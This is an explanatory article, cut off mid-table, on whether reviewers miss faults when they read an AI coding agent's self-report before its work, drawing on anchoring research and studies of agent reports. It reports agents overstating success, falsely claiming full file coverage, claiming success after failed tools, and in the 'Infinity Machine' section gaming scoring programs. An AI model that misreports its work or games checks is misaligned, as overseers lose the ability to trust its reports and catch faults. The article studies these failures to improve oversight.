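# Does reading an AI agent's own report first make reviewers miss faults in its work?

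## What a reviewer receives when an AI agent hands over its work

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a file editor, a command line or a web browser, with little supervision. People use agents for tasks such as changing software, analysing data and filling shopping carts. When the agent stops, a reviewer has to decide whether to accept what it made.

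The reviewer gets the work and, nearly always, the agent's own written account of it. The account takes a minute to read, while the work may run to thousands of lines. But the account may be wrong, and a reviewer who first reads "all tests pass" may check the tests less carefully. If that happens often, people who design oversight procedures have a reason to hide the account, or at least delay it.

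Coding agents are the best-documented case. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works. A program sends the user's request to a language model, which produces either a tool request (to run a command, say) or a message for the user. After a tool request, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the text so far and queries the model again. The turn ends when the model produces a message instead, possibly after hundreds of tool calls. The main product is often the code the agent wrote or edited, but every turn ends with a message, such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for".

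The artifact is the work itself, here the code. The self-report is the closing message, the agent's account of what it did and achieved. The trace is the record of the agent's steps, its tool calls and what the tools returned.

Reviewers can often see the trace, but it takes an extra step. Copilot, the agent from the code storage and review site GitHub, leaves session logs of its reasoning and tool use, and each saved change links to them, according to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*. OpenAI's Codex attaches citations of terminal logs and test outputs to a finished task, as described in *Introducing Codex*. *Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) points out that raw traces are often too long to use during a review. It also distinguishes the model's explanation of why its fix works, which is another claim by the agent, from the output of a test program,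 which is a record of something that happened. That record still needs care, because the agent may have written the test.

The trace seems to contain information that the finished code lacks. Fan and Tian (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, had AI reviewers examine 339 agent-written implementations. With four ways of presenting or using the trace, the reviewers found 4 to 7 percentage points more of the known problems than when they saw only the code changes and the surrounding project. The reviewers were AI models and the list of known problems was synthetic, so the size of the gain may differ for human reviewers.

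### Why the report usually comes first

Software teams mostly review code through pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change with a title and a description, and when an agent opens one, the description is its self-report. The page shows this description first. GitHub's *Pull requests* describes separate tabs for the description and comments (Conversation), the code (Files changed), and the results of automated tests (Checks). The trace is harder to reach, because the reviewer has to follow links in the saved changes.

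In *Review output from Copilot*, GitHub asks people to check the agent's pull requests thoroughly. By default, though, GitHub does not run a project's automated workflows on Copilot's changes until a person approves the run. This is a sensible security measure because a workflow can have access to secrets. But if those workflows include the tests, a reviewer may read a statement that tests passed when the project has not yet run its own.

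Reviewers usually start with the description. In *Code Review Comprehension*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025) watched ten experienced reviewers carry out 25 real reviews while thinking aloud. In 23 of them, the reviewer began by building up context, starting with the title and description. From these the reviewers formed a first mental model of the change and some expectations of what a good solution would look like, which they then compared with the code. In the other two reviews, they skipped this phase because they already had the context. Similarly, somebody who gave an agent its task already knows what the change is for, and may need the description less than a colleague who is new to it. The study is small, and it observed ordinary development work rather than reviews of agents' work.

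In a chat, the self-report is the last message, so it is the first thing a returning user sees. Developers' instructions to the model reinforce this. OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* recommends prompting the model to start its final message with a quick explanation of the change, refer to large files by path instead of printing them, and relay the important details of command output, because the user does not see that output directly. The user therefore reads the agent's description of a test run and has to look elsewhere for the actual output.

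For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. The developers rarely watched agents in real time and did most of their checking afterwards, often by skimming. One said he or she eyeballed the closing summary and concluded that the agent "did the right thing based on what it said". Another read and approved every line. Seventeen interviews cannot establish which habit is more common, but relying on the summary is the worrying one here, because the reviewer then judges the work by the agent's own account of it.

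Descriptions are still useful to teams. In *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description*, Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli (2026) found that developers value the statement of purpose and the explanation of the code because these preserve the reasons for a change. Any procedure that withholds the description loses some of that information.

### An invented example: five login attempts

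In an invented case, a company asks an agent to limit failed logins per account, so that nobody can guess a customer's password by trying thousands. The agent edits the login code, runs the tests and reports "limit of five attempts added, all tests pass". The code does stop at five failed attempts, but it counts them per browser session, so an attacker gets five more guesses at the same account with each new session. The test output in the trace also lists one test as skipped.

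The session-based count is a fault because the company asked for a limit per account and got a limit per session. A fault is a defect in the artifact measured against the task, whatever the self-report contains, so a reviewer could find this one from the task and the code alone.

"All tests pass" is a mismatch, meaning a difference between a claim in the self-report and what the artifact or trace shows. No test failed, but one was skipped, and most readers would take the sentence to mean that every test ran. To catch the mismatch, a reviewer has to compare the sentence with the test output, and so has to read the sentence at some point. The code covered by the skipped test may be fine, or the skipped test may be the one that would have exposed the session problem, in which case investigating the mismatch leads to the fault.

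The other half of the message, "limit of five attempts added", is literally true, but it omits that the limit applies per session, which is a serious fault. If the message had read "limit of five attempts per account added", the same code would have contradicted it. The wording "limit of five attempts per session added" would have pointed an attentive reviewer to the fault.

Real cases fall into the same categories. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) treat success at the task and accuracy of the report as separate properties. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports they sampled. In one case, an agent reported a list with "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button. That is a mismatch, and whether it is also a fault depends on what the user had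 asked for. In another, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong place and reported "Done". The pull request that the user cared about had not changed, so the error was both a fault and a mismatch. The user found it by looking at the artifact and seeing that the pull request still showed conflicts.

The distinction matters when an organisation decides whether to hide the self-report from the reviewer or only delay it. A reviewer who never sees the report can still find the session problem, but cannot find that the claim "all tests pass" is untrue. Somebody else, or a program, should then check the report, since other developers and later agents may rely on it. With a delayed report, the reviewer examines the artifact, records a judgment and only then reads the agent's account. The reviewer can still find mismatches and use any helpful explanation in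 the account, so an argument for delaying the report is not necessarily an argument for hiding it.

### Anchoring, automation bias and counting errors

Anchoring is when a value or claim that someone has already seen influences their later judgment. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply the idea to oversight in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, writing that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. In the login case, a reviewer who has just read "limit of five attempts added" may open the code looking for the number five, find it and move on.

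Automation bias is relying on a machine's output without enough checking. The EU's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to stay aware of this tendency. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, gives a definition by Mosier and colleagues that separates two errors. An omission error is overlooking a problem that the system did not flag. An example would be missing the session problem because the agent's message contains no warning about it. A commission error is following the system when it is wrong, which here would be approving the change because of "all tests pass".

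*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which participants prescribed drugs with or without software that warns of dangerous orders. The software cut prescribing errors by 58.8% when it worked correctly, but when it failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than they did with no software. A generally helpful aid can therefore leave people worse off than no aid in the cases where it fails. An agent's closing message is not an alarm system, though, and a reviewer might not be reassured in the same way when it mentions no problems.

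Delaying the agent's report directly counters anchoring, which depends on the order in which a reviewer reads things. But automation bias depends on trust in the source, so it can still affect a reviewer who reads the report late. For example, the reviewer might suspect the session handling, then read "all tests pass" and drop the suspicion.

To test whether any of this happens, researchers have to count what reviewers catch. The detection rate is the share of real faults or mismatches that a reviewer finds. A false alarm is a problem that a reviewer reports where there is none. Researchers need both numbers, since a reviewer who rejects everything never lets a faulty change through but also rejects sound ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats the monitoring of AI as signal detection, in which overseers gather cues until the evidence seems strong enough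 to act on. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses signal detection to distinguish sensitivity, which is how well people detect errors, from response bias, which is how readily they report one given the same perceived evidence.

Some made-up numbers show why the separation matters. Suppose two reviewers each judge ten faulty changes and ten sound ones. Anna flags eight of the faulty changes and one of the sound ones. Ben flags nine of the faulty changes and seven of the sound ones. Ben has the higher detection rate, 90% against 80%, but he mostly just objects to things. The standard index of sensitivity is

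d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of faulty items that the reviewer flags, F is the share of sound items that the reviewer flags, and z converts a proportion into units of the standard normal distribution. Anna's d′ is about 2.1 and Ben's about 0.8. If withholding the self-report turned reviewers from Annas into Bens, the detection rate would go up and the reviewing would get worse. Ordinary code review is messier than this, because one change can contain several faults and there is no fixed number of places to raise a false one. An experimenter would then have to count false alarms per review instead.

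### The question, stated exactly

An experiment to test this would use one task, one artifact and one self-report, and assign reviewers to groups at random. In report-first review, people read the self-report and then the artifact. In artifact-first review, they examine the artifact and record a judgment before they read the self-report. A third group never sees the self-report. All groups have the same time and the same access to the trace. The experiment would compare how often each group detects faults and how often it raises false alarms. Only the two groups that read the self-report can be compared on mismatches, because the third group has no claims to check.

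Artifact-first reviewers judge the work both before and after reading the report, and the experiment should keep both judgments. The first shows what they found unaided, but an organisation acts on the final one, and a reviewer may drop a correct objection after reading the report. The report-first group should also write down its findings. Otherwise, any gain in the artifact-first group might come from the extra effort of writing and not from the order. The experiment should include both accurate and misleading reports, because a reviewer at work does not know in advance which kind has arrived.

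Nobody appears to have published an experiment testing whether human reviewers miss more faults when they read an agent's report first. Estes and colleagues plan a study whose main measure, how often reviewers approve incorrect changes, is very suitable for this question. However, their study will vary the evidence from the agent's trace, not where the self-report appears.

The existing evidence is indirect. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 agent-written pull requests. Field data like these can establish how often descriptions diverge from the code and what then happens to the pull request, but they cannot isolate the effect of reading order, because nobody assigned reviewers to read the description late. Psychological and economic theory offers reasons to expect an effect, though some point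 in opposite directions. Researchers in financial auditing have compared auditors who did and did not see a client's figures before making their own estimate, and the client, like the agent, reports on its own affairs. Experiments on AI advice vary whether people see the advice before or after they form a view, but the advice concerns a decision the person is making, not finished work. Code review experiments involve the kind of work a reviewer would check. Studies of people checking an agent's finished work come closer to the actual handover, but do not randomly vary when the report appears. Experiments with AI models as reviewers can easily do so, but it is unclear whether we can learn anything about a person's sensitivity to reading order from a language model's.

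## How accurate agents' reports are in practice, and how reviewers respond

The harm from reading an agent's report first depends partly on how often such reports are wrong, since a reviewer loses little by trusting an accurate one. Published error rates range from under 2% to over 50%, mostly because researchers counted different things.

### False claims in coding sessions

The 37% figure from Yang and colleagues comes from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They drew 500 sessions at random and took one report of work from each where they could, which gave 435 reports. One author compared each report with the conversation and tool records that came before it, and another checked the result. A claim counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what they could support. A missing test alone was not enough. By this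 standard, 162 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more.

This standard is strict because one bad sentence in a long report is enough. It also treats trivial and serious errors alike. The developers had opted into logging and worked in public code repositories, so they may not be typical. Yang and colleagues decline to treat 37% as the rate for the whole collection.

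To find out what kinds of false claims agents make, they used a separate set of 339 claims. In each case a user had challenged the claim and the agent had then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. By far the largest category was overstated success, with 69.3% of the claims. Another 13.3% misreported an observation. For example, one agent filtered the output of a code checker down to a line stating that it had checked 236 files, then reported "All clean", although a later check found a formatting error. Faulty technical explanations made up 12.4%, such as presenting a guess about the cause of an audio problem as established. The remaining category, at 8.3%, was evidence attached to the wrong thing. One agent reported a new version as "deployed and healthy" when the health check referred to the old version. (The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because a claim could belong to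 several categories.)

An agent's overstated claim of success can look convincing, as it did in one database repair. A developer had reported errors about missing tables. The agent added code to set up the tables and said they would now exist before anything tried to use them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent discovered only after it was challenged that its setup routine discarded every block of database commands, because each block began with a comment. A reviewer who read the claim and then skimmed the change would have seen new setup code that appeared to match the agent's description. Catching the fault would have required tracing the routine line by line or running it.

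In many of the other cases too, the agent had edited the files and the tests had passed, but the agent wrongly concluded from this that "it works" or "it is done". A quick look at the artifact can therefore make a reviewer more confident in a false report, because the reviewer confirms the true part and stops checking.

The admitted cases also took time to sort out. Users sent an average of 4.3 further messages (median 3), and the agent spent an average of 12.7 minutes (median 5.6) responding and running tools, not counting the time users spent reading and thinking between messages. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 18% in a sample from other sessions. These figures cover only errors that somebody noticed. A false claim that nobody challenges causes no follow-up in the conversation, but the fault may turn up later in a place where it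 takes more work to fix.

### Why pull request descriptions look much better

Gong and colleagues arrived at a far lower figure when they compared the descriptions of 23,247 agent-written pull requests with the code. They flagged 406 of them, or 1.7%, as highly inconsistent. Nobody could read that many by hand, so they used a score:

s = 0.3 × s_s + 0.4 × s_f + 0.3 × s_t

Here s_s measures whether the description's length suits the amount of code changed. The term s_f measures whether the change touches the types of file that the description mentions, so a description of new tests scores low if no test file changed. The term s_t measures whether the wording suits the type of task, such as a bug fix or a new feature. The total lies between 0 and 1, and the researchers flagged every pull request that scored below 0.61.

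The researchers checked the score against 600 pull requests that two of them had labelled by hand. About 74% of the pull requests it flagged were misaligned (its precision), but it flagged only 54.8% of the misaligned ones (its recall). If these rates held across the whole collection, about 550 pull requests, or 2.4%, would be misaligned. This estimate is rough because the researchers chose the labelled sample to cover different scores instead of drawing it purely at random.

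They also classified 432 partly or fully misaligned pull requests by hand. In 45.4% of them, the main problem was "phantom changes", where the description claimed changes that the code did not contain. Another 22.0% understated the scope of the change, and 18.8% contained placeholder or generic text. Phantom changes are the most blatant of these problems, but understatement might be worse for reviewers who use the description to decide where to look. They may notice that a claimed change is missing when they look for it, but they have no reason to look for a change that the description omits.

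The 1.7% and the 37% are compatible because the two studies counted different things. Yang and colleagues counted a report if any of its claims was unsupported. Gong and colleagues gave each description a single score and flagged only the worst, treating even partly aligned descriptions as aligned when they calculated the 1.7%. Yang and colleagues could also read the trace, so they could check claims such as "the tests pass" or "the new version is running". Gong and colleagues had only the description, the changed code and a label for the type of task, and their score does not test what the code does.

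In the invented login case, the description "limit of five attempts per account added" would be false, because the code counts attempts per session. But its length would be reasonable, the change would touch the expected files, and the wording would suit the task, so the error would barely affect the score. An annotator who compared the claim with the code would mark it as unfaithful. The 37% is therefore more relevant to whether reports mislead reviewers, although it includes many small errors. The 1.7% is closer to a count of visibly broken descriptions.

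### Files that agents never opened

Reviewers cannot detect some false claims from the artifact alone. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to read a set of files and write up what they found. The five tasks included a security audit, a check of mathematical proofs and a decision on whether a payment service was ready for release. The researchers ran twelve models up to 20 times on each task, for 1,140 runs, and recorded which files' contents reached the model. They used a lenient standard, counting a file as opened if even one line unique to it appeared in a tool's output.

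In 67.9% of the runs, the agent left at least one required file unopened. All the files would have fitted in the models' working memory, so length does not explain the omissions. The instructions asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review, but 52.8% of the incomplete runs ended with an explicit false claim of full coverage, and another 27.5% ended without mentioning the gap. Counting both kinds, reports were misleading in 80.4% of the incomplete runs, or about 55% of all runs. The agents admitted the gap in the remaining fifth of incomplete runs. Among incomplete runs, the misleading share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

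The researchers had planted defects in the files, so they could also measure how good the reviews were:

| Coverage and what the agent reported | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and did not mention it | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened and claimed full coverage | 58.2% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed full coverage therefore tended to do worse work than those whose claim was true. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, but they had warned their readers. These percentages pool tasks of different difficulty. For example, agents admitted gaps more often in the proof-checking task, where defects were also harder to find, so the bottom row partly reflects that task's difficulty.

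The 67.9% should not be taken as a general rate. Smyth and colleagues chose large, scattered sets of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the tasks mainly by testing them on one family of models. But the result does show a limit of artifact-first review. The artifact here is a written review, which may look thorough even if the agent did not open all the files. A person who reads it before the agent's account of its coverage still cannot tell that files were skipped without checking the trace or reading the files themselves.

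### Failed tools and users' complaints

Agents appear to be more honest when a tool visibly fails. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gave six models a user's request together with the record of a failed step, such as a crashed test run or a missing attachment. The study set each failure in advance, so any claim of success was unsupported. It collected 3,600 replies, using 100 invented tasks and three sets of instructions. With ordinary instructions, 22.8% of the replies falsely claimed success. The rate was 9.3% when the instructions prohibited unsupported claims, and 0.8% when the model had to fill in separate fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action.

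The 22.8% averages very different situations. Among the first three models tested, false success reached 85% when the user demanded a choice between given answers, and was also common when the user asked the model to conceal the failure. It was near zero when the request was neutral or merely urgent. The tasks were short and artificial, and each kind of pressure was tested with a different task, so the comparison is only suggestive. The researchers included no tasks in which the tool worked, so it is unknown whether the stricter instructions would make models deny real successes.

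Smyth and colleagues applied no such pressure, and their agents misreported anyway. One possible reason is that a skipped step is harder to report than an error, even for a model that tends to be candid about errors. A crashed tool leaves an error message in the text that the model reads before it answers, but an unopened file leaves nothing, so the model has to notice that a step is missing. If this is right, reviewers should worry less about failures that the trace records explicitly and more about steps that the agent never took.

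Users complain about agents' false reports, but they complain more about some other failures. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for descriptions of agents failing the people who had given them tasks. It found 6,623 failures, of which 17.3% involved some kind of misrepresentation and 10.3% were false accounts of what the agent had done. One user found that one of 15 files lacked an update the agent had reported making. Agents that kept running without making progress (15.4%) and agents that ignored an explicit instruction (13.0%) drew more complaints than false accounts did.

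These are shares of complaints, not of tasks, and people can only complain about failures they have noticed. The second problem seems particularly serious for false reports. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, who rated how severe and how noticeable different failures were. Across the 23 kinds of failure, users tended to rate the more severe ones as harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between severity and noticeability. False accounts of actions were among the severe and hard-to-notice failures. But only 14 to 17 people rated each kind, and some had never experienced the failure they were rating.

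### Evidence that descriptions are usually sound

Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) found in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* that agents describe their code about as well as people do. They compared 24,014 merged pull requests by agents with 5,081 by humans. They used language models to turn each description and each code change into a list of numbers, and measured how similar the two lists were. Agents averaged 0.936 and humans 0.929 on one similarity measure, and 0.825 and 0.782 on another. The differences are small, but all favour the agents.

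Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, found a more mixed pattern. A pull request can contain several commits, which are saved steps, each with a short message. The agents described these steps somewhat better than humans did, with commit messages that matched the code more closely (0.72 against 0.68). They were slightly worse at summarising the whole pull request, with descriptions that matched the commit messages less closely (0.86 against 0.88).

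This is decent evidence that most descriptions are about the right subject, but weak evidence that they are true, because a false description can be very similar to a true one. In the login example, "limits attempts per account" and "limits attempts per session" are very similar, but only one is correct. Comparing descriptions with commit messages is even less reliable because the agent usually wrote both, so a false claim repeated in both would raise the similarity. Ogenrwot and Businge also looked only at merged pull requests, which excludes those that maintainers rejected, perhaps because of a bad description.

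People also write vague or wrong descriptions, and software teams cope with this. A high error rate for agents would not by itself justify new review procedures if colleagues' descriptions were equally unreliable. Yang and colleagues did not examine human reports, so their 37% does not establish whether agents' reports are less reliable than people's.

The age of the data is another limitation. Ogenrwot and Businge, Pham and Ghaleb, and Gong and colleagues all used the same public dataset, AIDev. According to Pham and Ghaleb, the agents' pull requests in its curated part date from December 2024 to July 2025. Agents have changed a great deal since then. The tests of unopened files and failed tools used newer models and still produced many false reports, so the problem persists. But the studies measured such different things that nobody can calculate a trend from them.

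Agents' own accounts can also expose misconduct. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) presents a system in which agents search for solutions to research problems and a program scores the results. Four times, agents exploited a weakness in the scoring instead of solving the problem. One task was to build a neural network that could add ten-digit numbers using as few adjustable values as possible. The agents got the count down to one by rewriting four other values as fixed constants in the code, which the scoring did not count. They disclosed this in their final message, under a heading about review risks. In a search for planets, an agent wrote in its notebook that events with only one or two dips in a star's light earned extra credit, and it submitted 279 of them.

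In both cases the agents had written the exploit down before Ganesan found it in the scores. Ganesan concludes that reading the notebooks is an easy way to detect such behaviour, which seems right, since a reviewer who saw only the score and the solution would have taken longer to find the exploit. But the agents did not disclose the other two exploits this way, and they disclosed the adding-network exploit in answer to a question about risks. The planet notebook is also a working record, so it resembles a trace more than a closing message. Four incidents in one person's project cannot show how often agents disclose exploits, but they are a reason not to discard what agents write.

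### How maintainers treat inconsistent pull requests

Reviewers do not seem to simply believe descriptions, since they accept inconsistent pull requests much less often than others. Gong and colleagues found that maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project, accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the rest. The flagged ones they accepted took an average of 55.8 hours, compared with 16.0 hours for the other accepted ones. Flagged pull requests were still less likely to be accepted after the researchers adjusted for the size of the change, the type of task and which agent had written it.

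Reviewers may well notice gross mismatches and reject the work, but the gap of 52 percentage points in acceptance rates exaggerates this effect. GitHub's agent Copilot wrote 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests, and maintainers accepted only 3.4% of those. Without Copilot, the published figures give acceptance rates of roughly 62% for flagged pull requests and 82% for the rest, which is still a substantial gap of about 20 points.

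Many of the flagged pull requests may also have been unfinished. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that a pull request contains changes, and to look for markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress) or phrases saying that the agent is starting work. Closing an empty pull request doesn't show that a reviewer recognized that its description was misleading, because there was nothing to accept. Consistent with this explanation, flagged pull requests received fewer reviews on average than the others (0.42 against 0.74) and fewer comments, although these differences are small. If maintainers had usually rejected them after carefully comparing the text with the code, one might expect more discussion.

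These figures cannot measure anchoring, because they include no comparison group of reviewers randomly assigned to examine the work before reading the agent's report. Projects that receive poor descriptions may also be more or less strict than others.

Such data do not show the faults that matter most, which are those a reviewer overlooks because the description is plausible. A pull request with such a fault is recorded as an ordinary acceptance, and the score probably does not flag it either. An accepted pull request that the score does flag may not be a mistake, since the code may be fine even though the description is bad. Measuring missed faults requires knowing which faults were present, and Gong and colleagues did not assess whether the code was correct.

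The 28.3% figure still shows that reviewers do not accept everything that comes with a description, and that a badly broken description does not ensure the code is accepted. Anchoring is more likely to matter when the description is believable.

### What reviewers say they rely on

Reviewers say they put little weight on what an agent writes. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries and asked them the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. Almost 65% had less initial trust in AI-written code, while 11% had more.

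Respondents chose what most often convinces them that they have checked a change enough to approve it. For AI-written changes, 55.2% chose being able to reason through all the critical cases themselves, compared with 28.5% for human-written ones. Fewer chose tests that cover the risky behaviour for AI-written changes (23.8%) than for human-written ones (41.0%). Only 8.8% chose an explanation of an AI-written change, either from the person who had prompted the AI or in the description. For human-written changes, 15.9% chose the author's explanation, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

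The respondents also ranked eight review activities by how much time they take, with 1 meaning the most. Working out a change's purpose from its description ranked lower for AI-written changes than for human-written ones (an average of 4.01 against 2.98), while running the code ranked higher (4.91 against about 6). When part of a change remained uncertain, 43.9% would block an AI-written change until somebody resolved the question, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. One reviewer commented that they trusted only code, not evidence generated by a language model.

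*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a second paper by the same group, appears to draw on the same 239 people, so it is not independent confirmation. It reports how willing they would be to accept, without further explanation, a change that has passed all automated checks. The gap between human-written and AI-written changes was largest for refactoring, which means reorganising code while keeping its behaviour the same. For such changes, 52.3% would probably accept a human-written one and only 19.7% an AI-written one. Suspicion is reasonable here, because an agent can sincerely but wrongly claim that behaviour hasn't changed. For simple cleanup, 73.6% would still accept the AI-written change. The question about AI always came after the one about humans and was worded slightly differently, which may have somewhat inflated the differences.

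Respondents described in their own words what they had started or stopped doing since AI-written pull requests became common. Of the 200 answers with enough content to classify, 62.5% mentioned more active checking, such as running the code locally and inspecting the tests. Similarly, a participant in the survey by Mittal and colleagues had made a habit of reading the changed code before saving it instead of trusting the agent's summary.

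If reviewers behave as they say, a false report should do less damage than the error rates alone suggest, but there is reason to doubt that they all do. The survey recorded stated habits, which tend to be more careful than actual ones, and people annoyed by AI-written pull requests may have been more likely to answer it. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed, for example, often skimmed. However, they were checking agents they had set to work themselves, which may feel less formal than deciding whether to accept a stranger's contribution.

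Reviewers who distrust a description can also still be influenced by it. A reviewer can consider the description worthless as evidence, spend half a minute on it, and still open the code with its list of changes in mind. None of the survey questions covered the order in which people read things.

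## Why reading the report first could change what a reviewer finds

Suppose two equally skilled reviewers examine the login code, and only one has read the message "limit of five attempts added, all tests pass". That reviewer might be more likely to miss the session problem, for at least four reasons. Their judgment may shift towards what the message claims, they may recall only knowledge that fits it, they may be unable to disregard it, or they may decide that a careful check is not worth the time. There is also good reason to expect them to be more likely to find the problem, because they know from the message what the code is for and where to look.

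It matters which explanation is right, because a reviewer who is saving effort might check properly if missing a fault had worse consequences for them, but higher stakes would not help a reviewer who cannot disregard the report.

### Anchoring and insufficient adjustment

The classic demonstration of anchoring comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked them whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then to estimate the percentage. Those who had seen 10 typically said 25%, and those who had seen 65 said 45%. Everyone could see that the number was random, and payments for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

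Tversky and Kahneman attributed the effect to insufficient adjustment. People start from the number they have seen, move away from it if it seems wrong, and stop too early, perhaps at the first value that seems plausible. In the login case, a reviewer might start from "this works", notice some oddities, and settle on "this works, apart from some untidy code".

Mussweiler, Englich and Strack object in *Anchoring effect* that plausible starting values also produce anchoring, even though people have no reason to adjust away from them. Agents' claims are usually plausible, so insufficient adjustment may be a poor explanation of what happens in the cases that matter most for review.

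If people stop adjusting too early, giving them less time should make anchoring stronger. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 participants and found no such effect. In one study, people estimated quantities such as the top speed of a house cat after seeing an example answer. A seven-second limit made them answer faster but not significantly more anchored. The researchers recommend discarding the current version of the model, though they still think some version is promising, perhaps one in which people adjust back and forth. Their time limits ranged from one second to about two minutes, so the studies don't show whether an extra half hour would help a code reviewer.

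Anchoring is hard to avoid. Mussweiler and colleagues describe an experiment in which trial judges with an average of more than 15 years' experience considered a sentencing demand made by a computer science student in the role of prosecutor. Judges who considered a demand of 34 months gave sentences almost eight months longer than those who considered one of 12 months. In other experiments, warning people about anchoring and telling them which way it would shift their judgments did not reduce the effect. Reviewers who distrust agents' reports, as many say they do, may therefore be less protected by their distrust than they expect.

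### Selective accessibility

Mussweiler and colleagues prefer a different explanation, selective accessibility. When people compare a quantity with an anchor, they test whether the two might be equal by looking for knowledge that would fit. Somebody considering whether 65% of UN members are African might recall that Africa is a huge continent. This knowledge then comes to mind more easily than knowledge that suggests otherwise, and it has the most influence on the final estimate.

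A reviewer who has read "limit of five attempts added" might similarly ask whether the code limits attempts to five. They would look for a counter, the number five, and an error message after the fifth failure, and they would find all three. They may never ask whether the counter belongs to the account or the session, because they don't need to know that to test the claim as written.

If this explanation is right, thinking harder about the report's claim could increase its influence on the reviewer. Mussweiler and colleagues cite experiments in which people who generated more knowledge consistent with the anchor were more strongly anchored. If insufficient adjustment were the cause, more thought should move people further from the anchor. To avoid this influence, reviewers would need to consider how the claim might be false, or look at the code without a claim to test.

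The evidence for selective accessibility is weaker than it once looked. In the work that Mussweiler and colleagues call its most direct support, people compared the average price of a German car with either 40,000 or 20,000 marks, then had to recognise words on a screen. People given the higher price were quicker to recognise names such as Mercedes and BMW, while those given the lower price were quicker with names such as VW. This is what we would expect if each price had brought matching cars to mind.

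However, Harris, Blower and colleagues found no evidence for the theory in five experiments (*Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, 2019). *The use of category and exemplar knowledge*, the entry on the car price article in FORRT's database of replications, lists their work as a failed replication. Röseler and colleagues regard the theory as falsified. That seems slightly strong, since Harris and colleagues also argue that some tests of the theory have a shaky basis, and such tests can neither support nor refute it. Still, anchoring itself is much better established than any explanation of it, so it would be unwise to design a review procedure that works only if selective accessibility is true.

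### The curse of knowledge

People also find it hard to ignore something once they know it. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, asked 51 business students to predict eight companies' 1980 earnings from reports that included figures up to 1979. Other students saw the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings filled in, and earned money for guessing what the first group had predicted. Their guesses moved towards the actual earnings, even though the first group had not seen those figures.

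Camerer and colleagues express the size of the error as a weight:

guess = w × actual earnings + (1 − w) × uninformed prediction

Someone who completely ignores the extra information has w = 0, and someone who assumes that everyone else has it too has w = 1. The students fell in between. Telling them the right answer after each guess did not noticeably reduce the error, but having them trade assets whose value depended on the uninformed predictions cut it by about half.

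One company illustrates how this might happen. Its earnings rose from $3.37 a share in 1979 to $3.66 in 1980. The report mentioned that an acquisition had reduced the 1979 figure by about 30 cents and would probably have less impact in 1980. To someone who already knows that earnings rose, that sentence seems to point clearly to the increase, but a reader who doesn't know may overlook it.

Code may have the same effect on a reviewer who already knows what it is supposed to do. A variable called "attempts" looks clear to someone who has just read that the code limits attempts, but someone who hasn't might ask whose attempts it counts and over what period. This is an extrapolation, because the students were guessing other people's predictions, not judging the quality of any work. If it holds, telling reviewers to disregard a report they have already read will achieve little, even if they try.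 An experiment could test this by including a group that reads the report and is then told to disregard it.

### Saving effort

A reviewer might also miss a fault because they made a reasonable decision not to look for it. Inspecting the work is worthwhile if

p × d × L > c

where p is the believed chance that the work contains a fault, d is the chance that an inspection would find it, L is the loss if the reviewer misses it, and c is the cost of looking. Suppose an inspection takes one hour and finds 60% of faults, and a missed fault costs ten hours to put right. The reviewer should then inspect if p is above 1 / (0.6 × 10), or about 17%.

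A reviewer who starts out believing that 37% of such changes are faulty expects an inspection to save 2.2 hours, so it is worth the hour. (The 37% is only for illustration, since Yang and colleagues' figure counts inaccurate reports and not faulty work.) If the reviewer then reads a reassuring report and lowers the estimate to 5%, the expected saving drops to 0.3 hours and the inspection no longer pays. Other changes to the numbers matter too:

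| Situation | p | d | L (hours) | c (hours) | Expected saving (hours) | Inspect? |
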